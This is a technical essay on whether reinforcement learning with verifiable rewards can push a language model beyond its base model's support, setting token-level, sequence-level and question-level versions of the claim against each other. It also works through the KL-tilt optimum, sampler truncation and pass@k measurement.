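# Can reinforcement learning leave a base model's support? The claim stated over tokens and over whole sequences

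## What the claim says, and the two levels at which it can be stated

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with unit tests. Training then makes passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues call RLVR the key driver behind "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

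Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model anything new or only makes it reliable at things it could already do occasionally. A common argument for the second view relies on support, the set of outcomes to which a distribution gives some probability. Because RLVR learns only from responses the model itself produces, the argument goes, it can never move the model outside the starting model's support. How strong this claim is depends on whether the "outcomes" are whole responses or single words, and on how much probability counts as "some".

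### How a language model writes, and what one update does

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a special end token or the response reaches a length limit.

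Write q for the base model, x for the prompt and y for a response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of everything before it:

q(y|x) = q(y₁|x) × q(y₂|x, y₁) × … × q(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a language model as a random process, starting from the same product. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give a response a probability of 0.36. The formula holds even when tokens depend on each other, because each factor is already conditional on the text so far.

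"Base model" here means the model just before the reinforcement learning under discussion, which need not be a raw pretrained model. Yue and colleagues start from pretrained models for mathematics but from instruction-tuned ones for coding. Several of the base models in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) are "distilled" ones, which DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the long reasoning of its stronger R1. A finding that RLVR adds nothing to such a model applies only to that stage of training. Some of what the base model can do may come from reinforcement learning on another model.

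In the version of an RLVR update that *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out, the model writes N responses to the same prompt and a checker scores each one, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's own score. If two responses out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct response gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The algorithm then gives that number to every token in the response and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of tokens with positive numbers and lower the probability of the rest. An unnecessary step in a correct solution therefore gets the same +0.75 as the step that solved the problem. Widely used variants follow the same outline but also rescale the numbers, limit the size of each update or penalise drift away from the base model.

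If all eight responses fail, every number is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Most of the intuition behind the support argument is that a correct response the model never writes is never checked, so no update rewards it directly.

The technical literature describes reinforcement learning on language models in two ways. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training from human preferences, presents both. In one, the model makes a series of choices, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. In the other, the whole response is a single choice, like pulling one arm of a slot machine with an enormous number of arms. Rafailov and colleagues note that ordinary practice mixes the two awkwardly, since the reward belongs to the whole response but the optimisation runs token by token. Hu and colleagues find both descriptions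 among current algorithms. So neither way of stating the support claim is obviously correct, and papers have used both.

### The claim, and what would follow from it

Yue and colleagues state the claim in its plain form, concluding that the reasoning abilities of RLVR-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". If this is true in general, we can estimate the limit of RLVR before any training by sampling the base model many times on each problem and noting which problems it ever solves. At best, RLVR would produce a model that solves those problems on the first attempt. Yue and colleagues therefore use the base model's success rate over 256 attempts as a stand-in for the upper bound, and measure how far the trained model's success rate on a single attempt falls short of it.

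If the claim is true, a developer whose base model never solves a class of problems would have no reason to run more RLVR on them and would need another source of solutions. Yue and colleagues suggest distillation from a stronger model, which they found can introduce reasoning patterns that the student lacked. If the claim is false, a developer who relied on repeated sampling of the base model would underestimate what training can produce.

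To test the claim one has to say what counts as being in the support. There are two definitions:

- The exact support of a model on a prompt is the set of outputs with probability greater than zero.
- The threshold support is the set of outputs with probability above a chosen cutoff. The cutoff for whole sequences is written ε (epsilon), and the cutoff for single tokens δ (delta).

The threshold version is the one that matters in practice, because nobody can draw enough samples to expect to see an event of probability 10⁻⁵⁰. It is also still used as a formal claim. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for exploring more widely during training, defines the threshold support over correct responses only and sets ε below the level that the training run's sample budget could detect. It then states as a theorem that the trained model's threshold support lies inside the base model's.

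Given these thresholds, the argument splits into two claims. The sequence-level claim is that reinforcement learning raises the probability only of whole responses to which the base model already gives probability greater than ε. The token-level claim is that it raises the probability only of next tokens to which the base model already gives probability greater than δ in the context where they occur. A token can be quite likely in a context that the base model would hardly ever reach.

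### Why the two levels agree at zero and separate above it

The relation between the levels follows from the product formula in three short steps.

*The two levels coincide for exact support.* A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it is above zero exactly when every token has probability above zero in its context.

*A likely sequence has only likely tokens.* A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Each factor is at most 1, so none is smaller than the product. If the response has probability above ε, so does every token in it.

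*A sequence of likely tokens can still be very unlikely.* If each of T tokens has probability above δ, the whole sequence has probability above δ^T. No stronger guarantee is possible, because a response whose tokens all have probability just above δ has probability just above δ^T. This bound falls exponentially with length. With δ at 0.1 and 200 tokens, it is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

A whole response can be very improbable even when each of its tokens is very likely. If a response has 200 tokens, about two short paragraphs, and the base model assigns each token a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole response has a probability of 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. Sampling the base model would produce this exact response once in about 1.4 billion draws on average.

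Now suppose that training raises the probability of each of those tokens from 0.9 to 0.99. The response then has a probability of about 13%, roughly 190 million times its probability under the base model. Every token that training promoted was already by far the most likely one at its position. But with ε set at one in a million, the response is outside the base model's threshold support and well inside the trained model's. So the token-level claim holds for this training run, but the sequence-level claim does not.

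The same calculation in reverse shows how demanding the sequence level is. To guarantee a 200-token response a probability of one in a thousand, every token needs a probability of about 0.966. Reasoning models write far longer responses. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 6,479 tokens for ProRL-1.5B, which was trained in an unusually long RLVR run, and at that length every token needs about 0.999.

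A program that always took the most probable token would write the one-in-a-billion response in this example on its first try. A low sequence probability is therefore a poor guide to how hard a response is for the model. It mostly reflects the response's length and the number of other ways the model could have continued.

This becomes a problem for the sequence-level claim when responses are long. Probabilities sum to 1, so fewer than 1/ε different responses can have a probability above ε. Wu and colleagues report an average token entropy (a measure of the uncertainty at each draw) of 0.44 for the base model behind ProRL, whose responses average 10,422 tokens. If the entropy is in natural-log units, multiplying the two averages gives a crude estimate of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ for the probability of a typical response. The same calculation for ProRL itself gives about 10⁻¹⁴⁶⁰. Neither model's typical response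 is in its own threshold support at any cutoff that a sampling budget could detect. Both sets are nearly empty, so one can easily lie inside the other.

The same two levels apply to agents that act in several steps, such as those working at a computer terminal, with a step in place of a token. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) scored the actions of an RL-trained agent and its base model by their negative log-likelihood under the base model, where a higher number means a less expected action. The average was 12.20 for the trained agent and 10.25 for the base model, and the two distributions overlapped substantially, so the trained agent's individual actions remained plausible under the base model. But log-likelihoods add along a trajectory, so a modest gap at each step can make the whole run very improbable. The study therefore uses a separate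 measure to compare complete trajectories.

Composition, which means solving a problem by combining steps the model can already perform separately, would also fall between the two claims.

### Counting by question

Hardly anyone cares whether a model produces one particular string of tokens. A mathematics problem has a great many correct write-ups. If a write-up has 27 places where either of two wordings would do, there are more than a hundred million versions of it. If a hundred million correct responses each had the 7-in-10-billion probability of the example above, the model would solve the problem about 7% of the time, even though each response's probability would be below a cutoff of one in a million.

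This gives a third level. For each question, let s be the total probability of all responses that the checker accepts. A model's question-level reach is the set of questions on which s exceeds a cutoff. Wu and colleagues call this an accessible set in the October 2026 version of their paper. A question is within reach if any one correct response has a probability above the cutoff, but as the example shows, it can also be within reach when no single correct response does. If the checker looks only at the answer, s also includes responses that get the right answer by bad reasoning.

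Researchers estimate reach with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For independent samples it equals 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the probability that a single response is correct. A question with a pass@1 of 0.1% has a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1024 of about 64%. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k estimates the share of questions that a model can solve within k attempts. The standard empirical test of the support claim compares the pass@k of the base and trained models at large k.

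A very large k makes the measure meaningless. Yue and colleagues concede that even uniformly random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and they base their case on values of k such as 128 and 1,024. A run of failures also does not prove that s is zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 samples without a success, s could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700 at the 95% confidence level. A model with that success rate would be poor at solving problems but could still be a usable starting point for RLVR, given enough samples per question.

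The token limit on responses also affects pass@k, because a response cut off before it gives an answer is scored as wrong. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) found that at a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of responses from ProRL's base model were cut off, compared with 2.0% of ProRL's. At about 32,000 tokens, the base model's share fell to 5.6%. Part of the apparent gain in ability at the shorter limit therefore comes from ProRL's responses being shorter, and a pass@k figure is hard to interpret without its token limit.

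### Four positions

Four positions on the support claim recur in the literature. Proponents of the reweighting view hold that RLVR only shifts probability among whole responses that the base model could already produce, and they cite a support theorem. Others reply that exact support rules nothing out, because the softmax at a model's output gives every token a probability above zero. On a token-level view, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026) supports with measurements, RLVR mostly moves probability among next tokens that were already candidates. The last position gives up the idea of a boundary and treats low probability as a matter of how much sampling is needed. This fits the result in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) that the number of base-model samples needed to find a set of good responses is inversely proportional to the set's probability.

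## The case that reinforcement learning only reweights whole responses

Two separate arguments support the reweighting view. The sampling argument is that training can reward only responses the model writes, so a response it never writes can never gain probability. The argument from the objective is that if training must keep the model close to the base model, the best distribution it could reach is the base model's with the probabilities of correct responses scaled up. Wu and colleagues gave both arguments in the first version of *The Invisible Leash* in July 2025 and have since revised the theory substantially.

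### The sampling argument

The Support Preservation theorem (Theorem 2.2 in that version) concerns a model trained by "standard on-policy gradient updates". On-policy means that each update uses responses from the model as it currently stands. Write π for the trained model. The theorem's conclusion is that, for every prompt x, the exact support of π lies inside that of the base model:

supp(π(·|x)) ⊆ supp(q(·|x))

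Wu and colleagues count only correct responses in these sets, so the theorem amounts to a limit on discovery. If the base model gives a correct response y\* a probability of exactly zero, RLVR cannot find it. The proof is an induction over training steps:

1. Training starts from the base model, so before the first update π equals q and the two supports are the same.
2. Suppose that after some number of updates the current model still gives y\* probability zero.
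3. The next update follows the gradient of an average, taken over the current model's own responses, of reward minus a penalty for drifting from q. The response y\* never appears among them, so it contributes nothing to the gradient.
4. Therefore the updated model also gives y\* probability zero.
5. By induction, no number of updates can bring y\* into the support.

Step 3 is well supported. For the reward term, it would hold even if the average were exact instead of estimated from samples, because a probability cannot go below zero. A smoothly varying probability that equals zero is therefore at its minimum, where its slope is also zero.

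Step 4 needs an extra assumption because, although y\* contributes nothing to the update, other responses do, and they move parameters on which the probability of y\* may also depend. The step is valid if the update acts on each response separately. For example, a rule could multiply each response's probability by a factor based on its own score, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, which would leave a zero probability at zero. In a neural network, all responses share the same parameters, so the step does not follow. Separate updates would also make RLVR useless on prompts outside the training set, because the model generates no responses to them during training.

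The theorem also needs true zeros, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge right after it that softmax models rarely have any.

A corollary extends the result to pass@k. As k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k on a question cannot tend to a higher value than the base model's. A model's pass@k tends to 1 if its probability of a correct response is above zero, and stays at 0 otherwise. If the trained model's probability is above zero, some correct response is in its support. By the theorem, that response is also in the base model's support, so the base model's pass@k also tends to 1.

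The ceiling that Wu and colleagues describe is very high. On a single question, each limit is either 0 or 1. If the base model succeeds once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, its limit is 1, and the corollary allows the trained model any pass@k, including 100% on the first attempt. The corollary rules out success only on questions where the base model's probability of success is exactly zero.

By the fourth version of Wu and colleagues' paper, in February 2026, the theorem was in an appendix as Theorem C.1, and the subtitle had changed from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin". The October 2026 version contains neither the theorem nor the corollary.

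More recent versions of the sampling argument rely on the limited number of sampled responses rather than on responses having zero probability. *MInTRL* (2026) argues that on-policy training with a finite number of responses behaves as though only responses likely enough to be sampled could earn reward. Its proposed method corrects the model's responses at a few points, so that training includes correct responses the model would hardly ever write alone. This version of the argument is more realistic, since with eight responses per prompt, a response with a probability of one in a million appears about once in every 125,000 visits to that prompt. But the gap at step 4 remains, because a response that is never sampled may still gain or lose probability through updates on others.

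### The argument from the objective

The other argument ignores how training proceeds and asks where it would end if it succeeded completely. Wu and colleagues treat the common RLVR algorithms as variants of one objective, to be maximised over distributions π:

E_π[R] − (1/β) KL(π‖q)

Here R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, so the first term is the accuracy of π. KL(π‖q) is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/q(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It measures in nats how far π has moved from the base model. The positive number β sets the relative weight of the two terms, and a large β means a weak penalty.

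The maximum has an exact formula. Take the base distribution, multiply each response's probability by exp(βR), and divide by whatever constant Z makes the total 1 again:

π\*(y|x) = q(y|x) exp(βR(x,y)) / Z

This is the exponential tilt of q. To see that it is the optimum, rearrange the formula to express q in terms of π\* and substitute it into the KL term:

KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖π\*) + β E_π[R] − log Z

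Putting this into the objective cancels the reward and leaves

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π\*)

The first part does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative and equals zero only when π and π\* are identical. So π\* is the unique best distribution.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to an agent's complete trajectories. Wu and colleagues derive the formula with Lagrange multipliers and also show that, among all distributions that achieve a given accuracy, the tilt is the closest to the base model in KL divergence. On this account, RLVR makes the smallest change that achieves the required reward.

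The tilt cannot leave the base model's exact support, because it only multiplies existing probabilities. The penalty also rules this out. If π gives positive probability to a response for which q is zero, the logarithm of π/q is infinite, which makes the divergence infinite, and no finite reward can offset it.

*ReFORM* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded actions, proves this and adds that the converse fails. Two bell curves with unit variance have the same support, because both cover the entire number line, but the KL divergence between them is half the squared distance between their centres, which can be arbitrarily large. Staying inside the support therefore doesn't limit how far a model can move from the base model. Moving all the probability onto a response with a base probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ gives a KL divergence of about 115 nats, which is large but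 finite.

Now weaken the penalty by letting β grow. Let c be the base model's accuracy on the prompt, and assume that c is above zero. The constant Z is then ce^β + (1 − c). As β increases, wrong responses lose their share, and the tilt approaches

q(y|x)/c for correct responses, and 0 for wrong ones.

In its strongest form, the reweighting view holds that perfectly successful RLVR reproduces the base model's distribution conditioned on being correct. Anyone with a checker can draw from this distribution without any training, by sampling the base model repeatedly and keeping the first response that passes. On this view, RLVR does the filtering once during training instead of at every use. The conditioned distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/c) nats from the base model, where c is the base model's probability of producing a correct response. For a question that the base model solves once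 in a thousand attempts, that is 6.9 nats for the entire response.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The formula predates RLVR. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applied it to fine-tuning language models on human preferences, for instance to make them less offensive. The paper treats the base model as a prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and the tilt as the resulting posterior.

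With a correct-or-wrong reward and a vanishing penalty, this is the standard form of Bayes' rule. The prior probability of a response is q(y|x). The probability that the response is correct, given its content, is 1 or 0. Multiplying the two and dividing by c, the overall probability of a correct response, gives q(y|x)/c for each correct response and 0 for each wrong one. With a finite β, the evidence doesn't fully rule out wrong responses, so they keep some probability.

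Korbak and colleagues describe training itself as variational inference, a search among the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. This is because maximising the rearranged objective above is the same as minimising KL(π‖π\*). They place the idea in an older framework called control as inference.

They wanted to explain why training includes a KL penalty. If training maximises reward alone and one response has the highest reward, the optimal model writes that response every time. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the optimal model splits all its probability among them, in any proportion. With the penalty, the optimal model keeps the base model's variety.

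The Bayesian reading makes the reweighting view intuitive, but it is a much better argument for the claim about exact support than for the claim that RLVR only brings out what the model already knew. Updating on evidence shifts probability among hypotheses and cannot raise a prior of zero. However, strong evidence can make a one-in-a-billion hypothesis nearly certain, and few people would say that someone who gave it those odds had already known it was true.

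### What the tilt implies

With a reward of 0 or 1, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor:

1 / (c + (1 − c)e^(−β))

This factor is at least 1 and below 1/c unless the base model is already perfect. If c is one in a thousand, the factor can't exceed 1,000 at any penalty setting. β = 5 gives a factor of about 129 and an accuracy of 13%, and β = 10 gives a factor of about 957 and an accuracy of 96%.

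Correct responses keep their relative odds because the tilt multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. If the base model is fifty times as likely to produce a clumsy correct proof as an elegant one, so is the tilted model. A method that is rare among the base model's correct answers is just as rare among the tilted model's.

The 1/c limit is much stricter than the token-level claim. Raising the probability of each token in a 200-token response from 0.9 to 0.99 made the whole response about 190 million times more likely. For a correct response, a tilt could produce that increase only if the base model's accuracy on the prompt was below about one in 190 million. If the base model was right more often than that, the increase would show that training had done something other than tilt.

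We can test this directly on a single prompt by collecting correct responses, computing log(π/q) for each, and checking whether the values are all the same and no larger than log(1/c). A model could fail this test even if it promotes only likely tokens and solves only questions that the base model can also solve.

The tilt also implies that pass@k cannot fall for any k, because the total probability of correct responses rises or stays the same, and so does the chance of at least one success in k attempts. However, Yue and colleagues, among others, report that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts. These losses are evidence against the tilt as a description of what training produces.

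In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues attributed losses at large k to tilting itself, arguing that rare correct responses might lose probability until the total for all correct responses fell. That cannot happen, because tilting multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is never below 1. The October 2026 version corrects the error and states both this factor and the result that tilting cannot lower pass@k.

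### The claim that entropy always falls

Versions 1 and 4 also contain a theorem that any RLVR update lowers the entropy of the model's output distribution, unless the reward is constant. Entropy is the average of −log p over a distribution's own outcomes, and it is high when probability is spread out. The proof takes the update to be a tilt and then uses the equation

H[π] = H[q] − KL(π‖q)

where H is entropy. Since KL divergence is never negative, entropy could then only go down. But the equation is false in general. The correct one replaces H[q] with the average of −log q over responses drawn from π, and that average can be much larger than H[q] when training favours responses that the base model found unlikely.

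The October 2026 version of Wu and colleagues' paper gives a counterexample with two responses. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and only the unlikely one is correct. A tilt with e^β = 9 changes both probabilities to 0.5 and raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.51 nats, so the faulty equation would give the new distribution an entropy of −0.19 nats, which is impossible.

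In this example, any tilt that raises accuracy from 10% to less than 90% also raises entropy. So when a base model is confidently wrong, training may have to make it less certain before it becomes accurate.

Entropy may still fall in practice. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and measured the entropy of the final answers, including wrong and missing ones. It fell in every comparison between a trained model and its starting point, for example from 1.30 to 0.66 for ProRL. This drop was observed in these models and does not follow from the objective.

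### What each conclusion assumes

The conclusions depend on different assumptions:

| Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero | True zeros; training only on the model's own responses; updates that act on each response separately |
| Leaving the base model's exact support costs infinite KL | True zeros; a KL penalty against the base model |
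| Correct responses keep their odds, none rises by more than a factor of 1/c, and pass@k cannot fall | A reward of 0 or 1; the base model as a fixed reference; an optimum that training actually reaches on the prompt |

The argument from the objective, in the last row, doesn't require any response to have zero probability under the base model, so the softmax objection doesn't refute it. Its weak points are the assumptions that the reference model stays fixed and that training reaches the optimum.

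Some training runs change the reference model, as ProRL does by periodically resetting it to a recent checkpoint. The penalty then applies to drift from that checkpoint instead of from the original model. If every phase reached its optimum, this would change little, because tilting a tilted distribution by the same reward gives another tilt of the original, with the two values of β added. The 1/c limit would still apply. But if a phase ends anywhere other than its optimum, the next phase takes that endpoint as its reference. The penalty then no longer pulls the model back toward the original odds, and deviations from them can accumulate.

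Even with a fixed reference, training may not reach the optimum. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which adopts their reading, says only that training approaches the Bayesian update as it converges. It adds that in practice, using an explicit KL penalty often differs little from stopping the run at a chosen KL.

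Wu and colleagues also apply the conditioned base model to runs with no penalty, citing methods such as DAPO. But having no penalty is different from having one that shrinks towards zero. However small the penalty is, it still selects the distribution closest to the base model among those that put all their probability on correct responses. With no penalty, all of those distributions score a perfect 1, including one that always repeats a single solution, so the algorithm determines which one training reaches.

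*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses an example where the algorithm departs from the tilt. The best response has reward 1 and a base probability of 1/6. A slightly worse response has a base probability of 1/3, and many worthless responses share the remaining 1/2. Each response has its own separately adjustable score. A tilt would raise the odds of the best response relative to the second-best.

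REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, moves these odds the other way while the worthless responses are losing probability. It changes each response's score in proportion to both the response's current probability and its advantage over the average reward, so the likelier of two good responses pulls ahead. Even if both had a reward of exactly 1, their odds would start at two to one and widen from the first expected update, whereas a tilt would keep them fixed. Training can therefore narrow the range of correct responses more than the reweighting formula allows, without removing any response from the support.

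Published figures for ProRL allow a rough check on a real model. If training only reweights whole responses by correctness, the mix of lengths among correct responses to a question stays the same, and so does the mix among wrong ones. Average length can then change only because the share of correct responses rises. Wu and colleagues report that average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while responses became 3,943 tokens shorter on average. Even if every wrong response had run to the limit of 32,768 tokens and every correct one had been empty, a rise of 10.9 percentage points would have shortened the average by only about 3,570 tokens, less than the reported drop.

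So on these benchmarks ProRL does not look like its base model reweighted towards correct answers. This check is loose, because the formula applies only to prompts the model trained on, and the evaluation sampled at a reduced temperature, which favours likely tokens. The shortening could also be explained by a training reward that counted overlong responses as failures, since the optimum would then reweight the base model's responses by a different reward.

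## The case that exact support rules nothing out

The support theorem concerns correct responses that the base model gives a probability of exactly zero. A standard language model has no such responses, because the softmax function that turns its raw outputs into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero.

### Why every string has some probability

At each position, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If token v has score z_v, its probability is

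p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets a positive share, although it can be tiny. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token that scores 40 below the top one has a probability somewhere between 3 × 10⁻²³ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

By the product formula, every string of such tokens that fits within the length limit also has a positive probability. The base model could therefore write any correct solution that fits, in any wording, as well as any gibberish that fits.

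The trained model also ends in a softmax, so its exact support is the same set. Its support therefore lies inside the base model's, as the theorem states, but so would the support of a network with random weights or a model that had memorised the answer key, so the theorem is uninformative about RLVR in particular. The corollary about pass@k is also uninformative, because its "ceiling" is 100% on every question with a correct response that fits within the limit. The infinite KL penalty for leaving the support never applies.

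### The concession and the reply

In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues concede that softmax models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, and that training may gradually raise the probability of responses that started near zero. In the October 2026 version, they state more exactly that every permitted finite response has a positive probability if scores are finite and no tokens are masked.

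They reply that many responses are so improbable that they are "effectively invisible to the training algorithm under finite sampling". They therefore replace zero with a cutoff ε, for which the first version suggests 10⁻⁴. This is reasonable in practice, but the original theorem doesn't cover responses that are merely rare, so the reply needs a new proof.

The first version offers one for a single update that tilts the current model and mixes in a share γ of some separate exploration distribution. Suppose the base model gives a response a probability of at most τ, and the current model is within a KL divergence of δ from the base model. After the update, the response's probability is at most

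γ + (1 − γ) e^β (τ + √(2δ))

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any one outcome can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. Wu and colleagues conclude that rare responses stay negligible when δ is small, but with no exploration and τ at 10⁻⁴, keeping the bound below 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires a δ of less than 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats for the entire response. If half of a model's responses are wrong, filtering them out raises accuracy from 50% to 100% and gives a δ of 0.69 nats. At that δ the bound is above 1, so it places no limit on a probability.

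The fourth version has a different proof, in which the probability of a response that training never rewards directly can grow by a factor of up to exp(2ηTK), where η is the learning rate, T the response's length and K the number of updates. Wu and colleagues let ε tend to zero and argue that any finite multiple of it is still negligible. But a sampling budget fixes ε. With η at 0.001, 1,000 tokens and ten updates, the factor is about 485 million, which would allow a one-in-a-billion response to reach a probability of nearly one half. Letting ε go to zero also brings back the original problem, because the threshold support then expands to the exact support.

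No proof could establish the general claim, because a pure tilt can violate it. Suppose the base model has twenty correct responses to a prompt, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the cutoff is 10⁻⁴, so none of them is in the threshold support. The base model's accuracy is their combined probability, one in 1,000, so a tilt with β = 10 multiplies each one's probability by about 957, to nearly 5%, and all twenty enter the threshold support. Training could also find them, because one of the twenty turns up once in 1,000 samples on average, even though any particular one turns up only once in 20,000.

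### Zeros that come from the sampling software

Exact zeros do occur in practice, because many sampling programs discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes the two standard methods. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Both methods give every other token a probability of zero and rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens to sum to 1. According to *FlashSampling* (2026), the inference program vLLM can apply top-k first and then top-p to the remaining tokens. Wu and colleagues generated their responses with vLLM at a top-p of 0.95.

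These zeros depend on the model's current scores, so training can move them. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. At a top-p of 0.95, the program keeps the first three, which add up to 0.96, so it can never draw the fourth. Suppose the third token tends to lead to wrong answers, and training lowers its score until exp(z) is half what it was, leaving the other scores unchanged. The probabilities become about 0.62, 0.31, 0.03 and 0.04. The first, second and fourth tokens now add up to 0.97, so the program keeps the fourth and discards the third. The fourth token's probability in the sampler has risen from exactly zero to about 4%, although training never sampled it.

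A training program can compute its update from the full softmax or apply the sampler's cut again. If it applies the cut, the update doesn't directly change the score of a discarded token at that position. The exclusion still isn't permanent, because the sampler recomputes the cut from the model's current scores every time it draws.

Truncation removes very little probability at each position but nearly all of it over a long response. Suppose top-p discards just 0.1% of the probability at every position, far below the 5% it is allowed. A response of 10,422 tokens drawn from the full softmax would then avoid all the discarded tokens only about once in 34,000 times. So the truncated sampler assigns exactly zero probability to almost everything the untruncated model would write at that length. Developers still truncate because it makes text more fluent, and they don't treat these zeros as evidence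 of what the model can't do.

Truncation does matter for measurement. If every correct response to a question contains at least one token that top-p discards, the base model will never solve it at that setting, however many samples are drawn. It might still solve it with truncation switched off. A pass@k curve measured at a top-p of 0.95 therefore depends on both the model and the sampler.

A mask gives chosen tokens a probability of exactly zero by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, for instance to force the output into a valid data format. Training cannot bring those tokens back while the mask is in place. But the developer chose the mask, which applies equally to the base and trained models, and can remove it without changing either model. The same is true of the length limit, which gives every longer response a probability of zero.

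Numerical rounding can produce zeros too. Single-precision arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so if a token's score is more than about 104 below the top one, its computed probability rounds to zero. In 16-bit half precision, a gap of about 17 is enough. The underlying score is still finite, and if training raises it enough, the computed probability becomes positive again. Software can also avoid the problem by working with logarithms, since the natural logarithm of 10⁻⁵⁰ is about −115, which either format can represent.

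### A cutoff on single responses excludes almost everything

Exact support includes every string, but replacing it with a cutoff on the probability of individual responses would exclude nearly everything the model writes.

The typical −log p of a whole response is the sum of the token entropies along it. The earlier estimate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ for ProRL's base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, comes from multiplying two averages that Wu and colleagues report, 0.44 nats per token and 10,422 tokens per response.

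This arithmetic is rough. Sampling used a temperature of 0.6, which means dividing every score by 0.6 before the softmax. That favours likely tokens, as does top-p, so the model probably gave the actual responses a higher probability than its entropy suggests. The product of two averages can also differ from the average of the products, because long responses may be more or less predictable per token than short ones.

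As a cross-check, the first version of the paper reports the base model's perplexity on its own reasoning for problems that it solved and ProRL did not. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p per token, taken here over the tokens the model actually wrote. Wu and colleagues found values from 1.30 to 1.47 across three benchmarks, or 0.26 to 0.39 nats per token. At 10,422 tokens, a response's probability is between about 10⁻¹⁷⁴⁰ and 10⁻¹¹⁹⁰. The exponent changes a good deal, but all of these probabilities are far below any cutoff a sampling budget could detect.

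Typical responses from other models are also extremely improbable. Of the nine models that Wu and colleagues measured, Qwen2.5-32B has by far the most probable typical response, because it averages only 1,426 tokens at 0.18 nats each. The same multiplication gives a probability of about 10⁻¹¹¹. For the 1.5B model, directly multiplying the token probabilities of a typical response in double precision would return zero, because the smallest positive number that format can represent is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

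This undermines the argument that training cannot act on rare responses. Practically every long response that RLVR rewards had a negligible probability before the model wrote it, and the model will almost certainly never write the same text again. If an update affected only that text, training would achieve nothing. Training works because raising the probabilities of the tokens in one solution also makes many similar solutions more likely.

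Lowering the cutoff doesn't help. With a cutoff of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, the support would include a 90-token answer in which every token had a probability of 10⁻²⁰, since the whole answer would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰. In practice, the base model would never write even that answer's first token. The same cutoff would exclude an ordinary response of 11,000 tokens at 0.44 nats each.

A cutoff on the average −log p per token would remove the effect of length, but it could miss a single improbable token that the solution needs. If a 10,422-token solution depends on one token with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, that token adds only about 0.004 nats to the average, so detecting it requires checking tokens individually.

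### From responses to answers to questions

Wu and colleagues have changed their definition of support across versions of their paper. The first version defines it as the set of correct completions (whole responses) with a probability above ε. They justify a value for ε with the 95% confidence bound mentioned earlier, by which a correct response that doesn't appear in k samples has a probability of at most about 3/k. That inference is valid, but a response that does appear need not have a probability above 3/k, and the arithmetic above shows that it almost never does. Sampling therefore can't tell us which long responses belong to the set.

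The experiments did not test this, because their tables count problems, while the theorems are about individual strings. The captions describe the tables as sorting completions into those that both models found, those only one found and those neither found. But the four counts for AIME 2024 add up to 30, the number of problems in that competition.

The fourth version, from February 2026, adds that support is defined "over answer-level correct completions". All responses that lead to the same verified outcome now form one class, whose probability is the sum of their probabilities. For a mathematics problem with a single correct answer, this solves the problem of length, because the class's probability is the model's accuracy on that problem.

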